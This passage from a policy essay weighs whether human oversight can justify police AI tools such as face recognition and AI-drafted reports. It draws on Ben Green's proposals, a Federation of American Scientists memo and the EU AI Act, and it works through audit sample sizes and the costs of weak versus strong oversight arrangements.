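Some objections to a tool would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Ben Green argues that perfect oversight could not justify a tool that violates rights or expands surveillance, and might make such a tool harder to oppose. With live face recognition, for example, two careful officers could confirm every match before anyone stopped a suspect, but the cameras would still have scanned everybody else in the street.

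People who would judge a tool by its oversight should concede that oversight can determine whether a use is acceptable when the harm comes from mistakes, but not when it comes from the use itself. For example, a city needs to decide whether it wants police to identify people in crowds, and it can't settle that with an audit.

AI-drafted reports are a harder case. The ACLU's argument about accountability applies even to a perfectly accurate draft, but a department could answer much of it by requiring the officer to dictate her account and her reasons first. The ACLU would accept software that tidies dictation, but it treats software that composes a narrative from the recording as a different kind of tool. A supporter of the thesis might call these two ways of using the same tool, so the disagreement is partly about terms.

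### Costs and paper promises

Some trials suggest that thorough checking can take more time than the software saves. That is a reason not to buy the software, but it doesn't count against judging a tool by its oversight, because a department that does so should include the cost of that oversight. If the total is too high, the department should not buy the tool. The danger is that it buys the tool for the promised savings and then reduces the checking to achieve them.

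Agencies can also adopt oversight rules without following them. A participant at the National Policing Institute's meeting described tools whose output people accepted without scrutiny. Nobody had decided to stop reviewing it, but the agency's culture did not require them to continue. Departments have likewise broken the rule that a face recognition match may be used only as a lead.

The best practical argument for rejecting AI tools as a class is that a council can easily confirm that its police have no contract for a drafting tool, but would need audits and case files to confirm that they use one carefully. This advantage is smaller for chatbots, which police can use without a contract. People who think a tool should be judged by its oversight can reply that approval should lapse unless the department publishes evidence that its checks work, but that is a much stricter position than the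 one most departments hold.

### Who has to prove that oversight works?

At present, the burden often falls on the people harmed by an error. Once a department starts using the software, a defendant has to show that something went wrong. Vendors could carry the burden instead, but they have an interest in the result. One agency told the San Francisco meeting that it had examined the data behind a vendor's claims of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method.

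Ben Green would require an agency to publish a written justification before it adopts a tool, and the public or an elected body would have to approve that justification. The agency would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", such as his own against police face recognition. It would then ask how far the decision depends on human discretion and how well independent tests support the software. If people will work with the software, experiments would have to show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. He suggests testing ordinary volunteers in a laboratory first, then the professionals who would use the software. He found no existing policy that required tests of people and software together.

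Green's scheme can give different answers for the same drafting program. A use-of-force report depends heavily on the officer's own reasons, so he would have her write it alone if the program were unproven. A well-tested program might write most of a routine theft report. This brings Green closer to the thesis than his title suggests, but he differs in presuming that oversight is ineffective until someone shows otherwise.

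As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. Such a rule would let residents reject a tool for reasons other than accuracy. But a council could approve a bad tool if its members cannot judge the evidence.

Few police departments could run the experiments. About three quarters of American agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The memo therefore recommends that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, fund new test methods and then assess every product and major update. The institute would share the results with all agencies, much as another federal institute already does for face recognition software. The memo proposes no federal mandate, so a department could still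 buy a product after seeing poor results.

A federal test could show how often a product's reports mention a weapon that wasn't there, but not whether officers in a particular department would notice the error. The memo leaves that to each department, which would write a strategic plan and introduce the software in phases. The first phase would be limited to a few officers who are comfortable with the technology, and to reports where errors matter less, such as those on traffic incidents rather than felony arrests. Before each expansion, the department would have to assess the last phase and fix any problems.

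Green wants evidence before a department adopts a tool, while the memo lets the department gather some of it from real reports. The drivers in those traffic reports would be the ones harmed by any errors. Staged incidents and closed cases could provide much of the same evidence without putting anyone at risk, so a department should use them first. The National Policing Institute reports that Georgia already runs a laboratory where state agencies can test AI before deploying it, but gives no figures on the errors this has prevented.

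A phase also needs a pass mark. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 traffic reports contain a serious error, a department would have to check 299 random reports against the recordings and find no serious errors. That result would be little evidence about felony arrest reports, because the Carnegie Mellon project found that error rates varied with the type of report. The department would need to test each new type, and a phase that ends on a fixed date without such a test only delays wider use of the tool.

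### Europe's mixture of bans and conditions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some police uses of AI and sets conditions for others. The bans, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Nobody may use AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is roughly how Clearview built its collection. Human review does not make either practice lawful.

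The same article bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance, so whether a use is banned depends partly on oversight.

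Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. When a system identifies someone remotely by face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a mistake by the police may put an innocent person in jail.

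Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for criminal cases. Christopher Gatlin was in jail in Missouri for much longer, so under that rule a log of the search in his case could have been deleted long before prosecutors dropped the charges.

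The same article turns the lead-only rule into law. Police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a face search of recorded images. They also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a particular suspect. But they don't need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. A search like the one in Gatlin's case, which began with a still of the attack, would probably fall under this exception.

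Before they first use a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. This is less than Green asks for, because a police force can describe its reviewers without testing whether they catch mistakes.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them for these uses to 2 December 2027. Until then, European police are subject to the Act's bans and to data protection law, but not to Articles 14 and 26. Even after that date, the duties may not cover report drafting, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence but does not name tools that write an officer's narrative.

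### One department under two arrangements

Suppose a department produces 10,000 AI-drafted reports a year. Under weak oversight, officers sign a statement that they reviewed the draft, the software logs who used it, and sergeants read the finished text. The department keeps no drafts, conducts no audits, and leaves it to officers to label reports as AI-drafted.

Under strong oversight, the officer uses the same software but first records a two-minute account of what she saw and did. The department keeps that account, the first draft and the footage for as long as it keeps the report. A clerk checks the labels against the log. Officers regularly practice by correcting reports that contain realistic planted errors. Each year, auditors check 300 AI-drafted reports and 300 similar reports written by officers without AI against the recordings, and the department publishes the results.

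| Question | Evidence under the weak arrangement | Evidence under the strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Do officers read the drafts carefully? | Signatures and the time before each one | Also the share of planted errors they catch |
| Did the software invent a disputed sentence? | None | The first draft and the officer's own account |
| How many reports contain serious errors? | Only those that someone happens to discover | An estimate from the audit |
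| Are AI-drafted reports less accurate than others? | Opinions | A comparison that can reveal large differences |

Suppose the auditors find serious errors in 6 of the 300 AI-drafted reports, or 2 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, or about 70 to 430 faulty reports a year. The weak department might have just as many, or several times more, and its chief could be unaware of any of them.

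If the auditors also find serious errors in 9 of the 300 officer-written reports, the department still could not claim that the software had made its reports more accurate, because a gap of 3 reports could easily be due to chance. The department would need roughly 3,800 reports of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 2 and 3 per cent. Playing all the recordings, at 25 minutes each, would take more than 3,000 hours. Only a very large department could do this alone, which is a good reason for the pooled federal research that the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes.

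The strong arrangement also takes time. The recorded accounts would take about 333 hours a year, and playing 600 recordings would take another 250. Together, that is 3.5 minutes per AI-drafted report, not counting the officer's checking. The Manchester trial did not find a time saving larger than this, but its results could not rule one out.

Suppose a defence lawyer discovers that a report describes a knife nobody saw. The weak department has little to show except the officer's signature, so the officer takes the blame. The strong department can show that the officer's recorded account mentioned no knife and that the software added one. If 40 of its 100 officers had missed a planted weapon that spring, the strong department would also have to explain why it kept using the software for arrests.

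Defence lawyers could use all of these records, so a department that is free to choose has a reason to prefer the weak arrangement. A council or state legislature could remove that reason by allowing only departments that keep the records and publish the audit to use the software.
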